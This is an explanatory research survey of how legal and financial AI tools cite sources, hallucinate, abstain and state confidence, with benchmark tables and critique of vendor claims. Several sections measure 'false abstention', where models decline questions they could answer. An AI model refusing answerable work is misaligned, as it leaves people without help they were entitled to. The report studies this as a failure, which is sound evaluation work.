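Researchers who test legal AI have concentrated on citations. Lawyers base their arguments on earlier court decisions, and a court can penalise a lawyer who cites a decision that does not exist or does not support the argument. There is less evidence on whether models abstain or give well-calibrated confidence figures on legal questions, and the most detailed evidence dates from October 2026.

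### Commercial research tools in 2024

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. In late 2023 and early 2024 they launched assistants that use RAG to answer questions from their databases. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such claims by putting 202 questions to three products. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they could not later pick only the ones the tools got wrong.

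Eighty questions covered general legal research, including some from bar examination courses. Another 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed, 22 rested on a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers graded every answer by hand:

- An accurate answer was correct, and its citations supported its key claims.
- A hallucinated answer contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim.
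- An incomplete answer was a refusal, an irrelevant reply, or a correct reply without citations for its key claims.

This definition of hallucination covers much more than fabricated citations, so the rates below are not comparable with counts of invented cases. An independent grader agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers. The last column is calculated from the others and excludes the incomplete answers.

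| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, hallucinated on about as few questions as Lexis+ AI, but only because it gave so few complete answers. Almost half of its complete answers contained hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without a search tool. It hallucinated on more questions than the three products did, but the complete answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The researchers prompted GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it abstain less.

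Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. If Lexis+ AI's errors had built up evenly with length, 350-word answers would have had a hallucination rate of

$$1 - (1 - 0.21)^{350/219} \approx 0.31$$

Length could therefore explain slightly less than half of the gap between 21% and 44%. Westlaw's higher rate would still matter to lawyers, because they have to check the whole answer.

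Many of the errors involved real documents. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on searching cars as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. When asked about notable opinions by a judge who never existed, it named a real case that another judge had decided. Both answers would have passed a check that only confirmed the cited case exists.

### The vendors' replies and the newer products

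The first version of the study left out Westlaw's main research assistant because Thomson Reuters had turned down several requests for access. The company then objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for research into cases and statutes, as the trade news site Artificial Lawyer reported in *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). Thomson Reuters also gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, and they found the 33% rate when they tested it in May 2024.

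In a second reply, Thomson Reuters said the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a third settled disagreements. It suggested that the researchers had asked types of question that its customers rarely ask. LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data pointed to a much lower hallucination rate. It also said that its promise covered linked citations, which users can follow to review the source.

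The mix of questions probably explains some, but not all, of the difference. Hallucination rates were also high on general research questions, and the tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions, which a critic might have called unfair. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article in an online journal for legal researchers, quotes a commentator who complains that the companies rely on unpublished internal data.

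The 2024 figures do not describe the products now on sale. LexisNexis introduced its Protégé assistant in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new version of its CoCounsel assistant that August. LexisNexis has also changed its marketing and now talks about reducing hallucinations, according to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). Meanwhile, a court fined a lawyer $3,500 after the lawyer defended a filing by quoting the company's earlier promise.

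Thomson Reuters has published some results for CoCounsel. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026), a vice-president of the company, reports that lawyers reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 tasks that would each take a lawyer about six hours. They preferred it to the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks. Alexander gives no citation error rate but warns that a real case cited for something it does not support can be more dangerous than an invented one, because it is harder to notice.

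Such an error reached a federal appeals court in *U.S. v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, after a lawyer filed a brief prepared with CoCounsel. According to LLRX, the brief cited real authorities, but the court found false quotations and misleading arguments in it. One case cannot show how often this happens.

### A comparison with lawyers

Vals AI, a benchmarking company, collected 200 research questions from US law firms for a newer test, *VLAIR* (2025). In July 2025 it put them to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Practising lawyers answered the same questions and could use any tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited authorities 40%, and presentation 10%.

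The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the specialist products scored 78–81% and ChatGPT 80%. A press release from Alexi gives the lawyers' accuracy as 71%. On cited authorities, the specialist products scored an average of 6 percentage points higher than ChatGPT.

These percentages are average marks, not the share of answers that were right. Graders awarded up to three points for accuracy and took points off for omissions and small mistakes. A score of 80% could mean that four answers in five were perfect and the fifth scored zero, or that most answers had a minor fault. The number of zeros is a better guide to serious errors, since graders gave a zero for an answer that was substantively wrong or missing. The lawyers received fewer zeros than the AI products, but they often gave correct, short answers that left out something the graders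 expected.

The test scored both missing and wrong answers as zero, so products had little reason to abstain, and they seldom did. Midpage and ChatGPT each reported eight times that they could not find the right documents, and Alexi did so twice. ChatGPT often then answered from memory, which sometimes earned it partial credit.

The test cannot show whether the products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have improved, because it included neither company's product. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that all the market leaders are missing. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If vendors withdraw when they do badly, the published scores will overstate how well the market as a whole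 performs. Vals AI also has a customer relationship with at least one of the companies it tested.

### Invented cases in eight versions of ChatGPT

Many people who write court documents use a general chatbot instead of a legal product. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether newer versions of ChatGPT invent fewer cases. They compared eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, that had each been the default for free users. They gave every model the same 92 requests for legal documents, modelled on filings in which courts had found false citations. They then looked up more than 8,000 citations in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

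Liu and colleagues counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the reference belonged to a case with a different name. The rate was about 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models and fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, an increase too large to attribute to chance. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models. The rates are lower bounds on citation errors, because Liu and colleagues did not check whether the real cases supported the arguments.

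Newer models cite more cases per document, and they cite lesser-known cases. Obscure cases are harder to recall, but obscurity alone does not explain the later rise in the hallucination rate, because the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases and one of those models had the lowest rate.

As with long medical answers, a document with more citations is more likely to contain an error. The eight models produced an average of about 11 citations per document. If errors were independent, about 53% of documents of that length would contain at least one hallucinated citation at GPT-5.1's rate, and about 13% at the best GPT-4o rate. Errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would make the true shares lower. A lawyer using GPT-5.1 in this way would still have to check every citation.

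Recalling exact legal citations from memory is unusually hard for language models. On *LegalCiteBench* (2026), which has about 24,000 test items drawn from 1,000 US judicial opinions, the strongest models scored below 7 out of 100 when they had to recall citations without a search tool.

### Why counts of court cases are not error rates

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations. It listed about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives a count of 2,203 as of 19 October 2026. Of these, 1,264 dated from 2026, and 933 involved a real authority cited for something it does not support.

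The database is good evidence that false citations reach courts often and in many countries. It cannot provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. If the number of such filings quadrupled while the share with a false citation halved, the number with a false citation would double even though the tools had become more reliable.

The database also omits errors that nobody caught. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so more careful checking by judges and opposing lawyers would raise the count. Because invented citations are easier to discover than unsupported ones, the 933 cases, 42% of the total, do not show the relative frequency of the two. Most entries do not identify the AI tool, so the database cannot be used to rank products.

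### Using AI to check legal citations

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could take over some of the checking. They inserted errors into excerpts from real appeal briefs and added some false case summaries written by language models. About a quarter of the citations in the full collection contained an error. An agent based on GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors in the test portion, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8, found fewer errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were correct. In ordinary briefs, where false citations should be much rarer, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

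Some false alarms came from the test's 132 correct citations that were missing from CourtListener, a free database. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false, while the GPT-5 agent flagged 25.0% and confirmed many of the others elsewhere. People who represent themselves in court often have no access to Westlaw, so they face the same gaps when they check citations by hand.

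*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested seven models on 3,396 one-line claims about New York appeal decisions. For each claim, the models received the full text of the decision and had to say whether it supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it. A language model wrote the claims, altering accurate summaries to produce the false ones.

On average, the models accepted as supported 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of the claims that it did not address. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted 3.7% of the unaddressed claims, and the worst, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted 48.8%. The models had the most difficulty with claims that mentioned a precedent the decision never cites.

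The 15.4% figure may overstate the problem, because some of the labels are debatable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision named only the section of the traffic law that covers this offence, so Demir and Canbaz counted the claim as unsupported, though many lawyers would accept it. Gemini 3 Flash's lead is also slightly suspect, because the researchers used the same model to collect the example claims from real briefs.

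### When the right authority is missing

In all of these errors, the model cited an authority when it should have cited none. Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* tests directly whether models abstain when the right authority is unavailable. The test adapts CaseHOLD, a collection of multiple-choice questions drawn from US court opinions. When judges cite an earlier case, they often add its holding, the court's decision on a point of law, in brackets. In each CaseHOLD question, this holding is removed and the model must choose it from five options, four of which are similarly worded holdings from other cases.

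Demir changed the 5,314 test questions in two ways:

1. Every question received a sixth option, which stated that none of the listed holdings was the right one.
2. In a random 1,670 questions, a similar holding from another case replaced the right one, which made the sixth option correct.

In an invented example, a judge cites a case which held that a court cannot hear a late appeal. The altered question might replace that holding with one about late payment of a court fee. If a model chooses the replacement, that counts as a failed abstention. The other 3,644 questions still include the right holding, so a model that abstains on one of them by choosing the sixth option has made a false abstention.

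Demir compared six ordinary generative models with four decision models. A decision model is built on a language model but returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. TypeSafe released the first of these, Jev, in September 2026. The generative models were mostly small and inexpensive, and each ran with the least reasoning it allowed, so the results do not show how well the leading models perform with full reasoning.

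Coverage and the selective error rate in the table follow from the published figures and treat only a chosen holding as an answer.

| Model | Kind | Failed abstention | False abstention | Coverage | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% | 60% | 30% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% | 75% | 27% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% | 85% | 30% |
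| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% | 81% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% | 78% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% | 83% | 41% |
| Mistral Small | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% | 84% | 45% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% | 88% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% | 92% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% | 94% | 52% |

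Jev was the most cautious model, but 30% of the holdings it chose were wrong, the same rate as for pplx-decider, which answered far more questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest error rate among the holdings it chose, at 24%. These rates depend on how often the right holding is missing, which was 31% of the time by design. A lawyer whose searches usually find the right authority would see fewer errors.

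A decision model lets the user set a threshold on the probability it gives to "none of these". This probability separated the questions with and without a right holding fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.89 for pplx-decider and 0.78 for Jev. Without a user-set threshold, pplx-decider recognised 43.5% of the missing holdings, with 1.8% false abstentions. With a threshold that made it abstain more often, it recognised 57.7%, with 4.2% false abstentions. At the same rate of false abstentions, Gemini recognised 62.2%, but it cost about 55 times as much per question.

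The models saw only the passage in which a judge cited the case, so they had to infer which holding would fit, whereas a lawyer would read the case itself. Some of the replacements may have fitted the passage quite well. Prior knowledge could also have helped the models, because the opinions are public. Gemini picked the right holding 74.4% of the time on a sample of 406 original questions when given only the name and reference of the cited case, where guessing would give 20%. But replacing the names and references with fictitious ones lowered the models' accuracy by no more than 5.7 percentage points, so their results did not depend heavily on recognising the case.

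### Stated confidence in a wrong holding

Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 in a pilot on 1,000 questions, but did not ask the generative models for their confidence in the main experiment. In the pilot, the model chose a holding in 60% of the questions that had no correct one, with an average confidence of 91% in those choices. Its expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions.

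A lawyer who took the 91% literally would have been badly misled, but the confidence figures were still useful. When Demir treated any answer below 90% confidence as an abstention, GPT-6 Luna made about as few wrong choices as it did with a decision model added as a check. Finding that cut-off requires testing on questions with known answers, which a person using a chatbot has no way to do. The pilot covers one model and one way of asking.

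### Two models and the cost of a wrong citation

Different models often make different mistakes. In the study by Demir and Canbaz, only 8 of the 3,396 claims defeated all seven models. Demir therefore tried using a decision model to check a generative one, under two main rules:

- Under the veto rule, the system accepts the generative model's answer unless the decision model's probability for "none of these" exceeds a threshold.
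- Under the agreement rule, the system accepts an answer only if both models choose the same option, and sends every other question to a person.

A third arrangement, meant to save money, lets the decision model answer when it is confident and calls the generative model only for the remaining questions.

Checking reduces wrong citations but creates more work. To compare the two costs, Demir scores each system by

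$$\text{Cost} = k \times \text{wrong citations} + \text{unnecessary reviews}$$

where $k$ is the number of unnecessary reviews that would be as bad as one wrong citation. A review is unnecessary if the right holding was among the options.

The ratio plays the same role as the penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks. Suppose that whenever the chosen holding is wrong, all the other listed holdings are wrong too. The system should then cite a case only when its chance of being right exceeds $k/(k+1)$, which is 50% for $k = 1$, 83% for $k = 5$ and 91% for $k = 10$.

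Demir set the thresholds on 30% of the questions and measured the results on the remaining 3,720. Gemini alone gave a wrong citation on 18.4% of them and caused unnecessary reviews on 3.0%. Under the agreement rule with pplx-decider, wrong citations fell to 9.4% and unnecessary reviews rose to 12.7%. The resulting costs per 100 questions are:

| Cost ratio $k$ | Gemini alone | Gemini with the agreement rule |
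|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 |
| 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 |
| 10 | 187.0 | 106.7 |

The agreement rule is worthwhile if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than an unnecessary review. In litigation it is usually much worse, since a review takes a lawyer some time and a wrong citation can lead to a fine. But nobody has measured $k$ for legal research, and it will differ between a first draft and an appeal brief.

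The published share of correct outcomes barely changes, from 78.5% to 78.0%, but this understates the extra work for people. This share counts a question as correct if the system withheld a citation when no listed holding was right, and a person still has to deal with that question. The published figures imply that the combined system would give no citation for 32–44% of all questions, compared with about 22% for Gemini alone. About 14–17% of the citations it did give would be wrong, down from 24%.

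That is still too many to file without checking. At $k = 10$, the best arrangement for most pairs of models cut wrong citations to about 2% of questions or less, but it sent more than half the questions to a person. Choosing a threshold this way also does not guarantee an error rate on new questions; such a guarantee requires other methods.

### A checking model that runs on a firm's own computers

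Many law firms cannot send client documents to an outside service. Demir therefore fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model small enough to run on a single workstation, on 10,000 CaseHOLD training questions. Demir trained one version to reproduce Jev's probabilities, without using the right answers, and another on the right answers. The table compares them on the questions with the sixth option. The AUROC is again calculated from the probability for "none of these".

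| Model | Accuracy | Failed abstention | False abstention | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% | 0.658 | 0.504 |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% | 0.777 | 0.025 |
| Trained on the right answers | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% | 0.889 | 0.023 |
| Jev | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.784 | 0.056 |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B had the lowest rate of failed abstention of any model in the study, but only because it chose "none of these" for most questions. The version trained on Jev's probabilities closely matched Jev's behaviour, including its excessive caution, and was better calibrated than Jev. A firm could produce such a model in about 90 minutes without paying lawyers to label examples.

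The version trained on the right answers chose a wrong holding more often when none was right, but it is probably the better starting point for a firm that has labelled examples. Its AUROC is higher, so a stricter threshold should reduce its failed abstentions while adding fewer false ones than it would for the other version. Both versions were well calibrated partly because the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions. Demir trained each version only once.

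Jev's probabilities helped much less when the model could already do the task. Legal BERT, an older and much smaller model trained on legal texts, chooses between options and does not write answers. After fine-tuning on the right answers to all 42,509 training questions, it reached 75.7% accuracy on the original five-option test, close to Jev's 78.3%. Adding Jev's probabilities to the training raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points and cut the expected calibration error from 0.043 to 0.022. On the test with missing holdings, where Legal BERT had scored 61.3%, adding the probabilities made it abstain more often but did not improve its accuracy.

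## What has been measured in finance?

Financial questions often ask for one figure from a long document. The figure applies only to a specific company, period and unit, and an answer that gets one of these wrong can still look precise and quote a genuine source. Researchers have tested citation and abstention in finance with banking documents, company filings and professional examinations. There is less evidence on confidence, and it comes mainly from research assistants and forecasts.

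### A banking model trained to cite and to decline

Bank customers ask chatbots about fees, loans and branch hours. The answers change, so a chatbot has to take them from the bank's current documents and should decline when those documents don't contain the answer. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) describes a model fine-tuned to do both. The model is based on Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. More than 40 financial institutions use the system. Most of the researchers work at Backbase, which supplies software to banks.

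The training used 98,648 examples in two stages:

| Stage | Source of the examples | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A public set of synthetic questions with documents and cited answers | 43,581 |
| 1 | Questions generated from company filings | 16,773 |
| 2 | Common banking questions matched with web pages | 20,499 |
| 2 | Bank conversations with passages that do not answer the question | 17,795 |

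For the company filings, a language model wrote questions about short passages. A later step rewrote them as terse queries like those of real customers, such as "min credit score for mortgage". The researchers then mixed each source passage with three to seven others on similar topics and varied its position, because models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long input.

The bank conversations train models to abstain. Each example pairs a customer's question with passages on the right topic that lack the answer, and the target reply is "I don't know". In an invented example, a customer asks about the penalty for paying off a mortgage early, and the passages give only the bank's mortgage rates.

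Katerenchuk and colleagues tried proportions of unanswerable examples from 10% to 30%, in steps of two percentage points, and chose 22%. With too few unanswerable examples, the model gave unsupported answers. Above 26%, it declined too many questions it could have answered. They do not report the results for each proportion.

The paper also describes the 22% as a share of the whole training set, which doesn't match its own counts. The 17,795 unanswerable examples are 18% of the whole set, and 22% is their ratio to the other examples. All of them come in the second stage, where they make up 46% of the material. A developer copying the method would need to know which figure to aim for.

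The main test used 258 questions from three financial institutions. Each question came with five passages, one or two of them relevant, and some questions had no answer in the passages.

| Model | Answer quality (1–10) | Citation quality (0–100) | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, before fine-tuning | 5.70 | 80.2 | 4.3% |
| FinRAG-12B | 6.21 | 73.1 | 12.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.72 | 70.8 | 20.2% |

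Fine-tuning improved the answers but lowered the citation score by about seven points. Katerenchuk and colleagues attribute the drop to FinRAG-12B citing selectively, whereas the original Gemma cites many passages regardless of relevance. They didn't report citation precision, which would have tested this explanation. Their citation score is the average of five marks from a model judge, including one for the quality of the answer, so a score of 73.1 does not mean that 73% of the citations support their claims. The judge, GPT-4.1, was also one of the models tested.

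Refusals may also have affected the citation scores. In this test and in a comparison of four training methods, models that declined more questions had lower citation scores. This would happen if the judge gave low scores to "I don't know" replies, which have nothing to cite.

### How many of the refusals were correct?

Katerenchuk and colleagues call FinRAG-12B's abstention "calibrated", and say that Gemma declines to answer too little and GPT-4.1 too much. They mean that FinRAG-12B declines at a suitable rate. This is not the usual sense of the word, since the model gives no confidence figure and they report no calibration error or Brier score. They also do not report how many questions in the test were unanswerable, which is needed to judge whether the rate is suitable.

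Their comparison of training methods provides a minimum. It reports how many questions each version of the model declined and what percentage of those refusals were correct. The counts below are calculated from those percentages.

| Training | Declined | Correctly | Wrongly | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External data only | 1 | 0 | 1 | At least 47 |
| Internal data only | 45 | 24 | 21 | At least 23 |
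| All data at once | 120 | 47 | 73 | Unknown |
| Two stages | 34 | 19 | 15 | At least 28 |

The version trained on all the data at once correctly declined 47 questions, so at least 47 of the 258 had no answer in the passages. The two-stage version correctly declined only 19, so it answered at least 28 unanswerable questions, a failed abstention rate of at least about 60%. Of its 34 refusals, 15 were false abstentions.

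The final model declined 31 questions, but the paper doesn't report how many of these refusals were correct. Even if all of them were, the model would have answered at least 16 questions that it should have declined. The training probably helped, because the original Gemma declined only 11 questions, so at most 11 of its refusals were correct. But a bank should not assume that FinRAG-12B usually recognises when its documents lack an answer.

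The figures don't show that GPT-4.1 declined too often, either. It declined 52 questions, and at least 47 questions in the test should have been declined, but the number of correct refusals is unknown. GPT-4.1 had the lowest QA F1 of the three models, at 0.900, compared with 0.936 for FinRAG-12B and 0.964 for Gemma. This score combines the share of answers that are right with the share of answerable questions that get an answer. GPT-4.1's lower score suggests that it declined some questions it could have answered, though wrong answers would also lower the score.

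QA F1 cannot be used to determine which model abstains best, because it appears to exclude answers to unanswerable questions. The version trained only on external data had the highest score, 0.972, even though it answered 257 of the 258 questions, including at least 47 that were unanswerable. If those 47 or more answers had counted as wrong, at most 210 or 211 of its answers could have been right, and its score could not have exceeded about 0.90.

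The order of training had a large effect. When the model was trained on all the examples at once, it declined nearly half of the questions, most of them wrongly, and its answer quality fell to 3.28. Katerenchuk and colleagues think the model needs to learn to answer with citations before it learns when to decline.

Results from actual use are encouraging but don't measure abstention. At a large US credit union, Katerenchuk and colleagues compared 2,253 customer queries handled by FinRAG-12B with 1,044 handled by an older system. FinRAG-12B resolved 84.5% of its queries without a member of staff, compared with 77.4% for the older system. Customer satisfaction was 3.4 percentage points higher with FinRAG-12B, but that difference could be due to chance. Some resolved queries may have been answered wrongly, because a customer who accepts a wrong answer may not ask for a person. The two systems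 also used different base models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the abstention training.

### When a genuine quotation carries the wrong number

A bank or investment firm could ask a language model for stronger evidence than a citation, such as the exact line that contains a figure. Nandula tested models on this kind of evidence with Filing-Evidence, a set of 1,000 questions about 90 annual and quarterly reports from 45 large US companies. The companies file these reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and attach machine-readable tags that record each figure's value, unit and period. Nandula used the tags as an answer key instead of labelling the figures by hand.

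The model received three pages and had to return the figure, its scale, the page number and a word-for-word quotation. In 125 of the questions, none of the pages contained the figure and the right reply was "not found". A program checked that the reply was in the required format, that the page was one of the three, and that the quotation appeared on that page and contained the figure.

The table shows results for ten open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters, each given one attempt without extended reasoning. The exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which always reasons and was run at its lowest reasoning setting. The fourth column is calculated from the second and third and covers only questions whose answer was on the pages.

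| Model | Right, with valid evidence | Wrong but passed every check, per 1,000 questions | Wrong, as a share of answers that passed | "Not found" when the figure was absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% | 36 | 5% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.4% | 112 | 15% | 90% |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 73.3% | 64 | 9% | 97% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 70.9% | 110 | 15% | 94% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 66.7% | 77 | 12% | 99% |
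| Gemma-3-12B | 61.4% | 117 | 18% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9% | 102 | 17% | 88% |
| Phi-4 | 57.3% | 151 | 23% | 93% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 42.3% | 105 | 22% | 100% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 17.1% | 70 | 32% | 97% |

The fourth column matters most to an analyst whose software discards every answer that fails a check. About one in 20 of the remaining answers would be wrong with Qwen3.5-9B, and almost one in four with Phi-4.

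A model can quote a row of a financial table accurately and still report the wrong number from it, because the row doesn't include the column headings. Qwen3.5-9B was asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the nine months to 30 September 2025. It quoted the whole of the correct row, which has four figures in different columns, but reported −2,874 instead of 3,145. Its answer passed because both numbers are in the row.

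Units cause the same problem. A table may state "in millions" once, above the first row. If a model copies 3,145 correctly but reports it in thousands, the digits match the quotation but the answer is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Of the 944 wrong answers that passed in this setup, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from another period or column of the right line, and 13% were for the wrong item. Nandula suggests that a stricter checker could also require the column heading and the statement of units.

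The "not found" results look much better than most results on abstention. The task was unusually clear because the prompt explicitly offered that reply and the model had only three pages to search. A model can also score high by declining too readily. OLMo-3-7B correctly replied "not found" to 97% of the questions whose figure was absent, but it gave a right answer with valid evidence to only 17% of the questions whose figure was present. Some of its other replies to the second group may have been false abstentions.

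When models invented a figure, the checks rarely caught it. The ten models failed to reply "not found" in 82 of 1,250 cases, and 73 of those replies passed every check. A model can pass by quoting a real line that contains some other number. The 944 wrong answers do not include these 73 replies.

Nandula also gave each model a second attempt when its answer failed a check. This raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points but never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed. For Phi-4, the second attempt produced 31 more right answers and 16 more wrong ones that passed, bringing the wrong answers that passed to 167 per 1,000. When a check reports that a figure is missing from the quotation, the model can quote a different line that contains the figure instead of correcting the figure.

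Reasoning before answering was more useful. For all five main models that offer it, it reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, although one model's drop could be due to chance. The number fell from 36 to 16 for Qwen3.5-9B, the lowest in the study, and halved to 56 for gpt-oss-20b. *AbstentionBench* found that training for reasoning made models abstain less, but the errors in this study came mostly from misreading a table, which a model can correct by looking again. Reasoning made the output 8 to 67 times as long. It also lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy to 74.6%, mainly because the model often reached the length limit before answering.

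These results don't measure the error rate of a complete research tool, which would first have to find the right pages. The models' answers included no confidence estimates, so Nandula couldn't test whether a confidence threshold would have removed the remaining errors. An AI assistant reviewed samples of the questions, and Nandula did not check all of those reviews.

### Examination questions with a missing premise

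A customer or junior analyst may leave out a fact that a professional would ask for. For example, they may ask for the first year's depreciation on a machine that cost €100,000 and will last five years, without giving the depreciation method. Spreading the cost evenly gives €20,000 and a common accelerated method gives €40,000, so neither answer is justified until the method is known.

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RealFin*, built a test from such gaps. They took 1,178 questions in the style of two professional examinations, one in English for investment analysts and one in Chinese for accountants. They then wrote 842 versions of them that leave out a premise, such as the valuation model, the accounting standard or an assumption about interest rates.

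The revised questions were scored against the original answers, even though the missing premise was supposed to leave those answers unjustified. A model that guessed the original answer was therefore marked correct when it should have abstained. The five general-purpose models scored 74–81% on the original English questions and 86–90% on the revised ones, but this increase is not evidence that they noticed the missing premises.

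Dai and colleagues also made a version of the test that comes closer to measuring abstention. They replaced the original answer with "none of the above", which became the correct choice. The table gives the scores of all 15 models on this version and on the original Chinese questions, and shows whether the researchers ran each model on their own hardware or through its provider's service.

| Model | Kind | Where it ran | Original Chinese questions | "None of the above", English | "None of the above", Chinese |
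|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1-7B | Finance | Own hardware | 8% | 85% | 78% |
| XuanYuan3-70B | Finance | Own hardware | 11% | 85% | 62% |
| CFGPT2-7B | Finance | Own hardware | 3% | 75% | 55% |
| DISC-FinLLM-13B | Finance | Own hardware | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| FinGPT-7B | Finance | Own hardware | – | 4% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General | Provider | 73% | 72% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | Provider | 69% | 70% | 37% |
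| GPT-5.1-mini | General | Provider | 81% | 68% | 31% |
| Qwen3-Max | General | Provider | 76% | 60% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General | Provider | 81% | 57% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Reasoning | Own hardware | 11% | 89% | 85% |
| DianJin-R1-32B | Reasoning, finance | Own hardware | 14% | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Reasoning | Own hardware | 9% | 87% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | Reasoning | Provider | 80% | 73% | 71% |
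| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | Provider | 79% | 67% | 73% |

According to the paper's abstract, general-purpose models tend to guess, while most finance models fail to identify the missing premise clearly. The abstract does not mention that three finance models, Fin-R1, XuanYuan3 and CFGPT2, chose "none of the above" more often than every general-purpose model tested.

The other two finance models did very badly, but their scores are weak evidence about abstention. FinGPT had learned mainly to classify the sentiment of financial news, and it often replied with a label such as "positive" or a fragment of text. It got 2% of the original English questions right. DISC-FinLLM, built for conversations about finance, got 13%.

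Training in finance may not explain the higher scores of the other three, because the two GPT-OSS models, which have no special training in finance, did about as well as the best finance models. On the original Chinese questions, every model run on the researchers' own hardware scored below 14%, while every model run on a provider's service scored at least 69%. GPT-OSS-120B is unlikely to be that much worse at accounting than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so differences in how the researchers ran or scored the models probably contributed to this gap. For example, they limited replies on their own hardware to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some long answers.

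The published results may also contain an error. GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and DianJin-R1 each have the same score on the revised questions as on the "none of the above" version, to two decimal places and in both languages. The two versions have different correct answers, so the matching scores are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Even if the scores are accurate, they could reflect indiscriminate refusal, because "None of the above" was correct on every question in this version and a model that always chose it would score 100%. Wilcox and colleagues avoided this problem in their Arctic test by offering the option to abstain both when the right answer was listed and when it wasn't. RealFin has no such comparison, so it cannot measure false abstention.

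Dai and colleagues checked whether the eight models they ran on their own hardware could explain their choices. Fin-R1's explanation named the missing premise on 42.5% of the English questions, about half as often as it chose the right option. XuanYuan3's did so on only 8.4%, and GPT-OSS-120B's on 20.7%. On the Chinese questions, the figures were 41.1% for Fin-R1 and only 1.1% for GPT-OSS-120B. Fin-R1 is therefore the only finance model with reasonable evidence that it often noticed what was missing. The general-purpose models didn't take this part of the test, so the study has no comparable figures for them.

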